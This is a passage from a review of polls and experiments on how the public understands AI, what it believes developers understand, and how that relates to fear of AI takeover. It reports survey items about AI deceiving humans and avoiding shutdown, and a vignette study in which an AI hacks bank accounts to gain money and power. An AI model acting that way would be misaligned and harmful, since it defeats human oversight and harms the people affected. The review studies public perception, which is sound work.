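Pollsters ask people about their own understanding of AI much more often than about developers' understanding. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 American citizens in August, 16% said they understood what AI is "a great deal" and another 46% "a fair amount". Among people under 30, 34% chose "a great deal", compared with 5% of those aged 65 or over.

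This confidence doesn't have much behind it. Researchers led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 American adults in July 2026, and reported the results in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. They found that 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. The researchers also asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%, and someone who tossed a coin for each statement would expect to get 50%. (If people could also say that they didn't know, 48% would be more respectable, because those who weren't sure would not have had to guess.)

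Daily users were much more confident but only slightly better informed. Among them, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded that using AI seems to increase confidence faster than knowledge. Confident people may also be more willing to start using AI.

The 59% who think they understand the basics of how AI works presumably believe, correctly, that its developers understand at least that much. The disputed question is whether developers understand much more than the basics, and people's views of their own knowledge don't help answer it.

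Knowing how AI works is also different from knowing what it can do. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published it on its website. The pollsters asked whether AI could already do each of 16 things. Only 24% of respondents got 12 or more right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. Many knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half knew that it can deceive humans, and fewer knew that it can take steps to avoid being shut down.

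Older people did relatively well on this quiz. Almost half of the high scorers were 55 or over, while people under 35 made up more than a third of the low scorers. The Searchlight survey found roughly the opposite, with the youngest adults knowing the most about how AI learns. An older person may have read newspaper stories about AI systems that deceive people but still assume that programmers write the rules. A young person who uses chatbots for homework may know that programmers don't write the rules but not have read those stories.

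These differences make it risky to say that "people who understand AI" are more or less worried than others. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of opinion polls, says that those who understand more about AI are often more optimistic. In the Bryson Gillette survey, people who did well on the quiz were more likely than others to take the risks of advanced AI seriously, but people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert tended to share the views of the low scorers. A researcher who asked people to rate their own understanding could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who tested it. Neither result would show how well people think developers understand AI.

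### What people know about developers' aims

People may know even less about what developers are trying to build. In a study for the research company Public First, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) found that 44% of Americans were unaware that leading AI laboratories are seeking superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The laboratories don't hide this goal. In a survey of Americans the following year, Bryson Gillette told respondents that Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build superhuman AI.

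The 44% figure comes from a May 2024 report and has probably fallen since, because the companies have become better known and people such as Altman have often talked about their plans. But even if only a quarter of Americans are still unaware of those plans, that matters for Ruthenis's argument. If someone thinks OpenAI only wants to make a better chatbot, learning that its engineers don't fully understand the chatbot might only make them expect more wrong answers. The same fact sounds much worse to someone who knows the company is trying to build something more capable than any human. A campaigner might have to explain both facts, which is hard to do in five words.

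It also means an experiment could confuse the two kinds of ignorance. If people become more worried after reading that companies are building superintelligence they don't understand, the researchers won't know whether the superintelligence or the lack of understanding worried those people.

In a CBS News poll, large majorities of Americans thought that AI companies encourage the use of AI to gain more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought that the companies also want to make scientific and medical advances or simplify tasks for people. People who are suspicious of the companies' motives can still believe that developers understand their systems very well. Their suspicion may even encourage that belief, since a company that uses AI to gain power sounds like one that knows what its AI will do. People who distrust the companies for this reason may worry more about the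 people who run them than about the AI itself.

### Forced choices and invented opinions

Multiple-choice questions can make people's ideas about AI look much more definite than they are. Searchlight and Tavern gave people a list of explanations for how a chatbot replies, and many respondents may never have thought about it before. They could find "looking up the exact answer in a database" plausible when they read it without having already believed it.

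People's answers can look quite different when they aren't choosing from a list. *What do Americans think AI is* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which Pew Research Center asked American adults to say in their own words which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Robots and science fiction were named by 8%, generative AI and language models by 6%, and search engines by 3%. The question was about what AI is rather than how it works, so the 3% doesn't contradict the 45% who chose the database, but it does suggest that few people think of AI mainly as a kind of search engine.

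Someone who answers an open question with "robots" has told the pollster almost nothing about whether they think programmers write a robot's rules or whether anyone understands the result. The interviews in the CNTI study allow follow-up questions, which are probably the best way to find out what a person means by saying that a chatbot "thinks". But interviews are slow, and a small group of interviewees can't show how common a belief is among the public.

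Pollsters can at least let people say they have no opinion. In a survey by Eom and colleagues, a quarter of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it. Some may have had a balanced view, but many probably didn't know. A question about whether developers understand their own systems could produce many such answers, and pollsters should report them instead of dropping them.

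Surveys can also test whether people are making up their answers. In a survey on which technology companies Americans had heard of, researchers at Caltech included a fictional company called Moros among ten real ones to check whether respondents were paying attention. A pollster could similarly ask how well developers understand an AI system that doesn't exist. If most people confidently said that its developers understand it completely, their answers about real systems would be weaker evidence of considered opinions. Those answers might still be good evidence of a general assumption that someone always understands how a system works.

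Pollsters sometimes explain how AI works before questioning respondents, which makes it hard to tell what they already knew. Before asking about regulation, the Maryland researchers explained that the first computer programs followed rigid instructions but that newer ones learn from examples. Eom and colleagues similarly told people that generative AI learns patterns from existing data. People need to know what a policy is about to give a sensible opinion on it. But the answers then come from people who have just been corrected on the idea that AI follows a programmer's rules, and most of the public hasn't been.

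### When the right answer changes

A quiz can also measure vocabulary rather than knowledge of AI. Mishra concluded from the Searchlight data that only about half the public knows that AI can make things up. But the question was about what it means for an AI to "hallucinate", and 51% chose the right definition. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, a reasonable guess for someone who knows only the word's ordinary meaning.

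Two months later, Eom and colleagues asked whether people knew about the problem as well as the term. Only 46.6% of their respondents had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate" or make things up, but 74.4% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definite. More than half had seen this happen. Many people who would fail the vocabulary question therefore know about the problem from experience. The same could be true of developer understanding. A person who has never heard the term "black box" may have concluded, after watching a company repeatedly apologise for its chatbot, that the engineers don't fully know what it will do next.

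According to *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, only 16% of American adults passed an older true-or-false quiz on AI's capabilities and uses. The quiz's answer key marks as false the statement that AI can write basic programs by itself, which is now true. Comparing scores over time using that key would therefore make the public appear less knowledgeable as it learned what AI can do.

The Bryson Gillette quiz could have the same problem. According to its answer key, AI can't run a successful company, which may not remain true for long. The key also has AI unable to experience genuine emotions. Many people would agree, but that is a dispute about consciousness that a pollster can't settle by marking the other answer wrong.

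A quiz question on whether developers understand their systems would be even harder to mark. Developers understand their systems only in part, so "yes" and "no" would both be partly right, and their understanding could grow or shrink with each new model. A better survey would ask people how much they think developers understand, without marking the answers, and repeat the question every year. Researchers could then track changes in the public's view and compare it with what developers understood at the time.

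## Experiments on how people judge opaque and explained AI

A survey can show that people who find AI hard to understand also distrust it, but not that one causes the other. Researchers can test this more directly by describing the same AI system to two groups and telling only one how the system reaches its decisions. Most of these experiments use systems with a narrow task, such as forecasting sales or detecting skin cancer. They vary how well users understand the system but don't mention whether its developers understand it, so participants who get no explanation can assume that someone at the company has one.

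### A sales forecast without reasons

For *Employees' Appraisals and Trust of Artificial Intelligences' Transparency and Opacity*, Yu, Li and Fan (2023) asked 375 people in China with work experience to imagine a sales executive at a drinks company who makes weekly forecasts with an AI system. Half read only that the system announced its forecast, while the others also read how it had arrived at the forecast. The descriptions had the intended effect. When participants rated how much of the system's reasoning they could see, the first group averaged 2.0 out of 7 and the second averaged 5.9.

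Everyone then rated how much they trusted the system and how much they saw working with AI as a threat or as a challenge, meaning a chance to use their skills.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Forecast only | Forecast and explanation | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.97 | 5.48 | 1.2 |
| Challenge | 4.80 | 5.34 | 0.5 |
| Threat | 2.92 | 2.65 | 0.2 |

Opacity greatly reduced trust but only slightly increased the sense of threat. Yu and colleagues had predicted that people working with an opaque system would feel more threatened than challenged, but this was wrong by a wide margin. They suggest that employees have got used to AI and see it as efficient.

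The small effect on threat may also have depended on how much people thought they knew about AI. The study's regression implies that the explanation lowered threat by about 0.65 points among people who rated their own knowledge of AI at 3 out of 7, and made no difference among those who rated it just above 5. But people rated their knowledge after reading about the system, so the explanation may have made some of them feel more knowledgeable.

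The four "threat" items also measured concerns much milder than a takeover: whether working with AI seemed threatening, seemed long and tiresome, might reveal the person's weaknesses or might hurt their self-esteem. Someone who disagreed with all four could still expect AI to seize power.

### How well people think they understand a doctor

*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments, with 2,699 participants, on how well people understand medical decisions made by doctors and by algorithms. Participants rated how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm examines a skin scan for cancer, were asked to explain the steps, and then rated their understanding again. They had overestimated their understanding of both, but more so for the doctor.

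Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, found the same illusion for judges assessing whether a defendant will reoffend, recruiters watching video interviews and radiologists reading scans. About 400 people took part in each experiment. Some rated their understanding of the decision process straight away, and others had to explain the process first.

| Average understanding, 1 to 7 | Human, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated straight away | Human, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
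|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Before they had to explain anything, people felt they understood the human recruiter better than the AI, by roughly 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations. Explaining removed most of that gap, though they still felt they understood the recruiter somewhat better.

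Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another human makes it the same way. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at predicting who will reoffend, and others that ordinary people are very bad at it. Those told that people are good at it overestimated their understanding of the judge by 1.38 points, compared with 0.48 points for the others. The information did not reliably change how much participants overestimated their understanding of the algorithm. People do seem to think of AI as unlike themselves. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), participants placed a typical AI at 8.35 on a scale from feeling (1) to reason (9), and a typical person at 4.33.

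A short explanation can make people feel that they understand an algorithm. Cadario and colleagues ran Google adverts for an app that checks moles for skin cancer. One version added that the algorithm compares a mole's shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. People clicked on that advert 6.4% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the version without the explanation. The people who clicked may have felt that they understood the algorithm better, but the explanation gave no new information about the inside of the model, and a developer could write it without being able to say why the app had flagged a particular mole.

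That feeling can also mislead people. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports on a study in which doctors and members of the public used AI to help diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Explaining the AI's recommendation sometimes did more harm than good, possibly because the explanation was too persuasive.

Beliefs about developers could rest on a similar illusion. Someone may be confident that OpenAI's engineers know why ChatGPT gives a particular answer without having thought about how they would find out. A researcher could ask people how well engineers understand the system, have them describe the steps an engineer would take to explain an answer, and then repeat the question. A sharp drop in confidence would suggest that it had never been based on much of a mental model. The researcher could also check whether people's fear of an AI takeover had changed, even though they had been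 given no new facts about AI.

### Explanation or accuracy

People say they want AI to be explainable, but they may want it to be accurate more. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain. In samples chosen to resemble each country's population, people rated the importance of understanding an AI's decisions at about 3.7 out of 5, averaged over uses from reviewing parole to organising photographs. They cared more when the stakes were high or when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines.

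Nussberger and colleagues then asked participants to move a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, participants leaned towards accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation, both in a study of 112 people and in a larger one of 1,344. They leaned further towards accuracy when the stakes were high, even though that was also when they most wanted an explanation. In the larger study, however, the effect of stakes was tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations.

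The slider favoured accuracy, because an AI that is never right is useless however well its decisions can be explained. Participants also read that with an explainable AI "it is possible to know and to understand" how the AI decides, which doesn't specify who can understand it. Some may have imagined reading an explanation themselves, and others an engineer reading it. So people who gave up explainability may have thought they were giving up only their own understanding.

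A Danish survey seems to contradict this result. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, showed 1,027 adults 12 sets of three imaginary hospital AI systems and asked which they preferred in each set. The systems differed in six ways. Whether a doctor had final responsibility accounted for 46.8% of the weight in people's choices, the level of explanation for 27.3%, and performance for only 6.6%.

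But every system in the survey performed at least as well as a doctor, and Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that performance would probably have mattered more if some had been worse. Nussberger's slider, by contrast, went down to an AI that was not accurate at all. People could sensibly want accuracy first and then, once a system is as good as a doctor, care more about explanations than about further gains in accuracy.

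The Danish respondents mostly wanted the AI's decisions to be as explainable as a doctor's. Falling short of that standard reduced a system's appeal more than twice as much as going from a partial explanation to none. If people overestimate how well they understand doctors, as Cadario and colleagues found, they may be holding AI to a standard that doctors don't meet either.

How much people value explanations also depends on the kind of decision. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members who spent five days on the question. The juries preferred accuracy to explainability in health care, but valued explainability at least as much as accuracy in the other cases they considered. One reason they gave was that an explanation helps people learn and do better in future. That makes sense for someone who was turned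 down for something and can try again, but not for an AI takeover, because an explanation afterwards would come too late to be useful.

### The appeal of magic

If mystery made people afraid, those who know least about AI should be the most eager to avoid it. Most people expect a similar pattern. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked 301 people online whether those who know more about AI want to use it more, and 64% said yes. They also surveyed 36 executives at an insurance company, who all said they would target new AI products at customers who know more about AI.

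Tully and colleagues found the opposite in several studies. In one, 1,006 Americans took a 25-question test on AI, then said whether they would rather have a human or an AI do tasks such as inventing a recipe or a funny story. On a seven-point scale, preference for the AI was 0.10 points lower for each extra correct answer. The correlation was about −0.3, which is fairly strong for this kind of research. People who scored lower were also more likely to agree with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this partly accounted for their greater willingness to use it.

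A study of 1,000 people also measured fear of AI, with questions such as whether it will turn against humans, make them obsolete or make them lose their humanity. People who knew less about AI found it more magical, felt more awe and were more willing to use it. They also thought it was less capable and feared it slightly more (the correlation between knowledge and fear was about −0.1).

So the same people can be more afraid of AI and more eager to use it. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since someone may happily let AI write an essay today while worrying about what it will do in twenty years. But campaigners can't assume that making AI seem more mysterious will put people off it, because some may be more impressed. Companies may also have a commercial reason to keep AI mysterious. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025)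 asks marketers where to draw the line between creating excitement about AI and misleading people.

The pattern also depends on the task. In another study, Tully and colleagues randomly gave people either tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour, or tasks that need only things like logic. People who knew less about AI were keener than others to use it for the first kind and less keen to use it for the second. This fits the researchers' theory, because a machine that does calculations doesn't seem magical even to people who know little about AI.

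Careless answers could produce some of the same pattern. Someone who answers at random will do badly on the test and score near the middle of the preference scale. If most people prefer a human for telling funny stories and a machine for calculations, people who answer at random will seem unusually keen on AI for the stories and unusually reluctant to use it for the calculations. Tully and colleagues screened out inattentive people in several studies. In a study of students, 42% failed the attention check, but the result held with or without them. So carelessness probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though it may exaggerate it.

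None of the studies taught people about AI to see whether their attitudes changed. People who know more about AI also differ in other ways, including general knowledge, and Tully and colleagues could adjust for only some of these differences. Demystifying AI might therefore make people less willing to use it, as Tully and colleagues suggest, or it might have no effect.

Their findings are also weaker evidence against Ruthenis's argument than they seem. Someone who finds ChatGPT magical may still assume that OpenAI's engineers understand it, just as an audience assumes that a magician knows how a trick works. Ruthenis wants to tell people that the engineers don't understand it either, and people who believed this might find AI less appealing. Tully's questions were about how AI seems to the person answering, so they can't show how people would react to that news.

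### Blame for what nobody foresaw

Learning that developers don't understand their AI systems could make people judge the developers more or less harshly after an accident. People might excuse developers who couldn't have seen the harm coming, as they would excuse a driver whose brakes failed without warning. Or they might think it reckless to release a system that nobody understands.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) comes closest to testing this. In three studies with 1,153 participants, an AI system rejected a job applicant or gave a hospital patient low priority, and in some versions the patient died. The system either gave no reason, gave an acceptable one such as the applicant's lack of experience, or gave the person's sex or race as the reason. Participants then rated how much the AI, its developer and the organisation using it were to blame.

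Overall, an acceptable reason didn't change how much people blamed any of the three. A discriminatory reason made them blame the developer more and, to a lesser extent, the organisation. People reacted to what the reason was, and didn't seem to care much whether they got one.

In the third study, with 538 participants, Lima and colleagues told some people that the AI had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This is close to the picture of AI that Ruthenis wanted the public to have. But it barely changed people's views on whether the developer had programmed or controlled the decision, and it didn't change whom they blamed. So the study can't show how blame would change if people's beliefs did. It suggests that one sentence about training may not be enough to shift people's picture of AI, in which case a five-word slogan is unlikely to be enough either.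 Even if the sentence had shifted people's beliefs, those beliefs would have been about who wrote the rules, not about what the developer understood.

The participants' explanations suggest why the sentence had so little effect. Lima and colleagues sorted 993 of them by theme, and 443 mentioned that people had made the AI or that it could only follow its programming. The participants who gave these explanations blamed the AI about one point less on a scale from 0 to 6, and the developer about half a point more. Some may have meant "programming" loosely, but the idea that a programmer is behind the decision affects whom they hold responsible.

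*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story much closer to a takeover, in which a user asks an AI to make money and the AI decides on its own to hack bank accounts. Fifty people rated how much each was to blame on a scale from 0 to 100, giving the AI 78 on average and the user 45. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the outcome than the user, at 68 compared with 38.

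A second experiment with about 160 people added two versions. When the user told the AI to hack the banks, people mostly blamed the user. In the other version, the AI decided for itself to seek power, reasoned that money would give it more influence over society and then hacked the banks. Surprisingly, people blamed it about as much as the AI that had only been trying to carry out a request, with averages of 73 and 74. These ratings measure blame, though, and people can blame both AIs equally while being much more afraid of one that wants power than of one that is careless about how it makes money.

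When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story, people saw the developer as an important cause of the harm, even though the developer was far removed from the hacking. As a result, they attributed less of the harm to the user, but no less to the AI. Carro and Lagnado measured how foreseeable people thought the harm was, but didn't vary whether the developer could have foreseen it.

A better test would keep the incident the same and change only what the developers knew. One group would read that the developers understood how the AI chose its methods but overlooked a warning sign. Another would read that nobody, including the developers, could have known what it would do. Researchers should measure blame and fear separately, because one could rise while the other falls. People might forgive developers who couldn't have known but fear their AI more, because even careful developers can't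 watch for warning signs if there are none.

### From a diagnosis to a takeover

Nussberger's participants gave up explanations in exchange for accuracy, and a hospital can measure an AI system's accuracy by checking thousands of its past diagnoses, even if the system can't explain them. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI takeover by counting past cases, and even one takeover would be unacceptable. Someone could therefore accept a diagnosis from an opaque system and still object to an opaque system that is smarter than any human.

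Accuracy might not reassure people. A system that nearly always achieves its goals is welcome in a hospital, but if people suspect that its goals differ from theirs, the same competence makes it seem more dangerous.

People judging a medical system can also count on a doctor to overrule it. The Danish respondents gave more weight to having a doctor responsible than to anything else, so opacity may bother patients less when they know a person has the final say. Humans would not have the final say in an AI takeover, so experiments in which a human stays in charge could underestimate how much opacity would worry people about a takeover.

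There is some direct evidence that wanting an explanation from a medical AI is not mainly a sign of fearing AI in general. Ploug and colleagues also asked about fears of AI, and 37% of respondents had at least some belief that it will lead to a loss of control to machines. People who scored higher on the fear questions gave no more weight to explanations when choosing a hospital system. However, the fear score also covered unemployment, surveillance and accidental harm, so people who fear only a loss of control might answer differently.

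The explanations in these experiments usually describe something harmless, such as how an app compares moles, but an explanation of a more powerful system might be alarming. Carro and Lagnado's participants knew exactly why the power-seeking AI hacked the banks, which is unlikely to have reassured them. If interpretability researchers found a similar plan inside a real model, the public would understand the model better and have good reason to fear it more.

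## Surveys of attitudes to takeover and the singularity

If people fear what they don't understand, those who find AI hardest to understand should fear it most. Testing this requires asking the same people how understandable they find AI and how dangerous they think it is. Few researchers have done so, and the most useful study is about conspiracy theories.

### Perceived transparency and suspicion

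Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, studied which features of AI make people suspect a plot. Some conspiracy theories claim that governments and corporations secretly use AI to control the public, and others that the AI itself is plotting to control humanity.

The researchers recruited 300 Americans online and asked them to rate AI in general on four qualities: its transparency (how easy its decisions are to understand), its intelligence compared with humans, its autonomy (how far it can operate without human help) and how closely its interests match those of humans. Participants also said how much they agreed with ten conspiracy theories, and how much they worried that AI would cause something bad to happen to society or to themselves.

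Zhao and colleagues thought that people who saw AI as less transparent might feel more threatened by it, since transparency helps people predict and control what a system does. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Perceived quality of AI | Conspiracy beliefs | Threat to society | Threat to oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.08 |
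| Intelligence | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Shared interests with humans | −0.19 | −0.28 | −0.08 |
| Autonomy | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

People who found AI hard to understand were no more likely to believe the conspiracy theories. With 300 participants, the study could have missed a true correlation of about 0.1 in either direction, but not a strong one. Those who found AI harder to understand did see it as slightly more of a threat to society, but this accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how threatening people found it. Autonomy and shared interests were better predictors of both belief in the conspiracy theories and perceived threat.

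Even the weak link with threat to society may have little to do with transparency. People who found AI easy to understand also tended to think that it shares human interests (a correlation of 0.47). Based on the published correlations, the link between transparency and threat to society almost disappears (about −0.02) among people with the same view of AI's interests. This calculation could hide a real effect if understanding AI makes people think it shares their interests and so worry less. But people who like AI may also just rate it favorably on every question.

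### What changed people's suspicions

Zhao and colleagues ran three experiments to find out what causes suspicion. Participants read about an imaginary AI system, either a product recommender in a shopping app or a chatbot in a banking app. The descriptions differed in whether the system needed instructions or information from its users, and in whether it aimed to serve its users' interests or those of the app's developers or the bank. Participants then rated their agreement with conspiracy theories about the system from 1 to 7.

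| Experiment | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Serves users | Serves the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, 400 Americans | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| Banking app, 400 Americans | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| Shopping app, 797 people in the United States and China | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

Both changes made people more suspicious in every experiment, by 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. Every average was still below the midpoint of 4, so participants on the whole rejected the theories. Learning that the app served the company accounted for 14% of the variation in suspicion in China, but only about 1% among Americans in the same experiment.

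The effect of autonomy is hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions of an autonomous system raised privacy issues, so participants may have disliked the app gathering information about them without asking, rather than its autonomy. In two of the experiments, the descriptions also had effects the researchers did not intend. In the first shopping experiment, for example, people who read that the app served its users also judged it less autonomous.

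None of the experiments varied transparency, so this work can't establish whether making AI seem harder to understand would make people more afraid of it. Leaving transparency out was reasonable in research on conspiracy theories, since it had shown no connection with them in the survey.

### What the zero correlation leaves open

The survey's result is weak evidence about what people think developers understand, so it counts against Ruthenis's argument less than it seems to. The one transparency item that Zhao and colleagues quote is "in general, AI's decisions are easy to understand for lay people". Carla, the imaginary person who finds AI incomprehensible but is sure its makers know exactly how it works, would give this item a very low rating without doubting the developers.

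If most people are like Carla, we would expect a correlation of zero. The result is better evidence against the simpler idea that people fear AI because it mystifies them.

A high score for perceived transparency can reflect either knowledge or a mistaken idea of how AI works, and the two might affect fear differently. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, as many did in Searchlight's survey, could reasonably call its decisions easy to understand.

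The measure of conspiracy beliefs is also an imperfect measure of beliefs about takeover. Five of its ten items were about humans misusing AI, and the other five were about AI acting against humanity, such as "AI intentionally collects human information in order to monitor and control humanity". People who agreed with one set tended to agree with the other (the correlation was 0.78), so Zhao and colleagues combined them into a single score. That makes sense for measuring general suspicion, but only the five items about AI acting against humanity describe something close to a takeover.

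Combining them could hide an effect of doubting developers' understanding. A government that uses AI in a secret plan must be able to control the AI. Someone who thinks that nobody really understands AI might therefore find such a plan less believable, but find it easier to believe that the AI has plans of its own. These changes would cancel out in the combined score. Zhao and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check how transparency relates to each set of items.

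Two results in the paper also seem to contain printing errors. The regression coefficient for autonomy is printed as −0.317, with a confidence interval from 0.202 to 0.433. The minus sign is almost certainly a mistake, because an estimate can't lie that far outside its own interval and the simple correlation was positive. In a later analysis that combines all the studies, higher autonomy appears to reduce the sense of threat and shared interests appear to increase it, which is the opposite of what the separate studies found. The labels for autonomy and shared interests were probably swapped, because swapping them back makes the signs and sizes of the effects match the other results. Neither mistake changes the findings about transparency.

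### Fear and hope about the singularity

In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) surveyed 159 Americans about the singularity, which they define as the point when AI surpasses human intelligence and becomes self-improving. Participants rated their attitude to AI, their fear of the singularity, their more general feelings about it (such as optimism) and the consequences they expected from it.

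On average, participants had a mildly favourable attitude to AI (4.79 on a scale from 1 to 7) but were somewhat afraid of the singularity (3.38 on a scale from 1 to 5). People who were more afraid of the singularity tended to like AI less, but the correlation was only −0.30. General feelings about the singularity correlated more strongly with attitudes to AI, at 0.57.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model to estimate how fear and general feelings about the singularity each relate to attitudes to AI, with the other held constant. Among people equally optimistic about the singularity, more fear went with a more favourable attitude to AI, the reverse of the simple correlation. This is probably because the fear and feelings questions overlap so much that the model can't separate them properly. Since everyone answered only once, the study also can't show whether fearing the singularity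 makes people dislike AI or disliking AI makes them fear the singularity.

Coelho and colleagues asked participants whether they had programming skills (61% said they didn't), but didn't measure perceived transparency or beliefs about developers. Participants with programming skills expected slightly fewer bad consequences from the singularity, but they weren't significantly less afraid of it. This result could fit almost any view of how well developers understand AI, because knowing how ordinary software works might make programmers overconfident about AI or help them see how AI differs from it. The study was also too small to detect modest differences between groups.

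One of the fear items combined AI surpassing human intelligence with AI becoming uncontrollable, so someone who thinks AI will surpass humans but remain under control can't express that view by agreeing or disagreeing. This matters for Ruthenis's argument because learning that developers don't understand their systems might make people doubt that humans will keep control of AI without changing how intelligent they expect it to become.

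### How soon, and how likely

Many Americans expect superintelligence soon. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports forecasts from the AIMS survey, in which researchers asked a representative sample of American adults in 2023 when various kinds of AI would arrive. The median forecast for superintelligence was five years, or 2028, excluding those who said it would never arrive.

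These forecasts are probably rough guesses. The median was also five years for human-level AI, but only two for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a human. People who knew both terms would presumably have given similar dates for them. Many respondents may have used "five years" to mean "soon".

Most respondents (62.9%) supported a ban on AGI that is smarter than humans. Since 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, the share who thought AI might harm future generations had risen from 69.2% to 74.7%, and the share who thought it might harm them personally from 50.7% to 58.7%. The questions didn't specify a kind of harm, so a person who expected to lose their job to AI could have agreed with both.

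In the same survey, 51.5% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. YouGov had asked Americans the same question that year and got 46%. The two surveys differed by more than five points despite using the same wording, which is a good reason not to read much into small differences between polls with different wordings.

AI experts don't necessarily expect the same future as the public. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, with 1,100 members of the German public. Participants rated short statements about what AI might do within ten years. They scored how likely each was, from −100 (will not happen) to 100 (will happen), and how good or bad it would be, on a similar scale.

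| In ten years, AI ... | Likely? Experts | Likely? Public | Good? Experts | Good? Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can optimise itself | 58 | 45 | 29 | −10 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | 18 | −4 | −22 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | −51 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |
| explains its decisions | 30 | 0 | 52 | 6 |

The public's score of 18 for losing control of AI means that people leaned slightly towards thinking it will happen, not that they saw an 18% chance of it. Each person rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 25 experts rated each one. The 13-point gap on whether AI will optimise itself could easily be due to chance, but the 42-point gap on whether humans will lose control probably isn't.

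The statement about AI optimising itself comes closest to describing the singularity. Experts and the public both thought this would probably happen, but experts saw it as good and the public saw it as slightly bad. The two groups may have imagined different things, since an expert might think of a program that adjusts its own settings to run faster. That is routine, whereas a singularity requires systems that keep designing better successors. The public also thought self-optimising AI was much more likely than uncontrollable AI, so people evidently don't assume that self-optimisation leads to loss of control.

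Experts thought a loss of control was less likely than the public did, although they presumably know more about how opaque AI is. Like the researchers in O'Donovan's survey, they also differ from the public in other ways. Some may not know much about recent language models, since 11 of the 119 said they had only basic knowledge of AI.

People rated the last statement in the table, about AI that explains its decisions, at 6. That is well above their average of −20 for all 71 statements, but below the 16 they gave AI that carries out medical diagnoses. We would expect a higher rating for AI that explains its decisions if opacity were the public's main worry. The ratings fit Nussberger's finding that people like explanations but care more about what an AI can do for them.

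### American opinion in autumn 2026

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 73% of Americans surveyed were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned.

Another question in the same poll suggests that much of this concern is about people misusing AI rather than an AI takeover. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. At least 40% of Americans must therefore have been concerned about human survival but not chosen AI agents as the greater concern. People could misuse AI in this way even if developers understood their systems perfectly.

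A September CBS News poll found much the same. Most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, but even more worry that people will use it to do harm (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Many seem to have both worries.

Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could think human control important without expecting to lose it, just as people who think their drinking water is clean can still want the government to keep it clean.

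Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, was one of the people interviewed about the poll. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up the film "Terminator" and said that AI was "going to evolve" and that he couldn't do anything to control it. If a pollster asked him whether he was concerned about AI, his one answer would cover what seem to be at least two separate worries.

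The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 people that ended on 20 September. In the poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. More respondents thought slowing down AI development would be a good thing (55%) than a bad thing (13%).

### Distrust of motives and doubts about understanding

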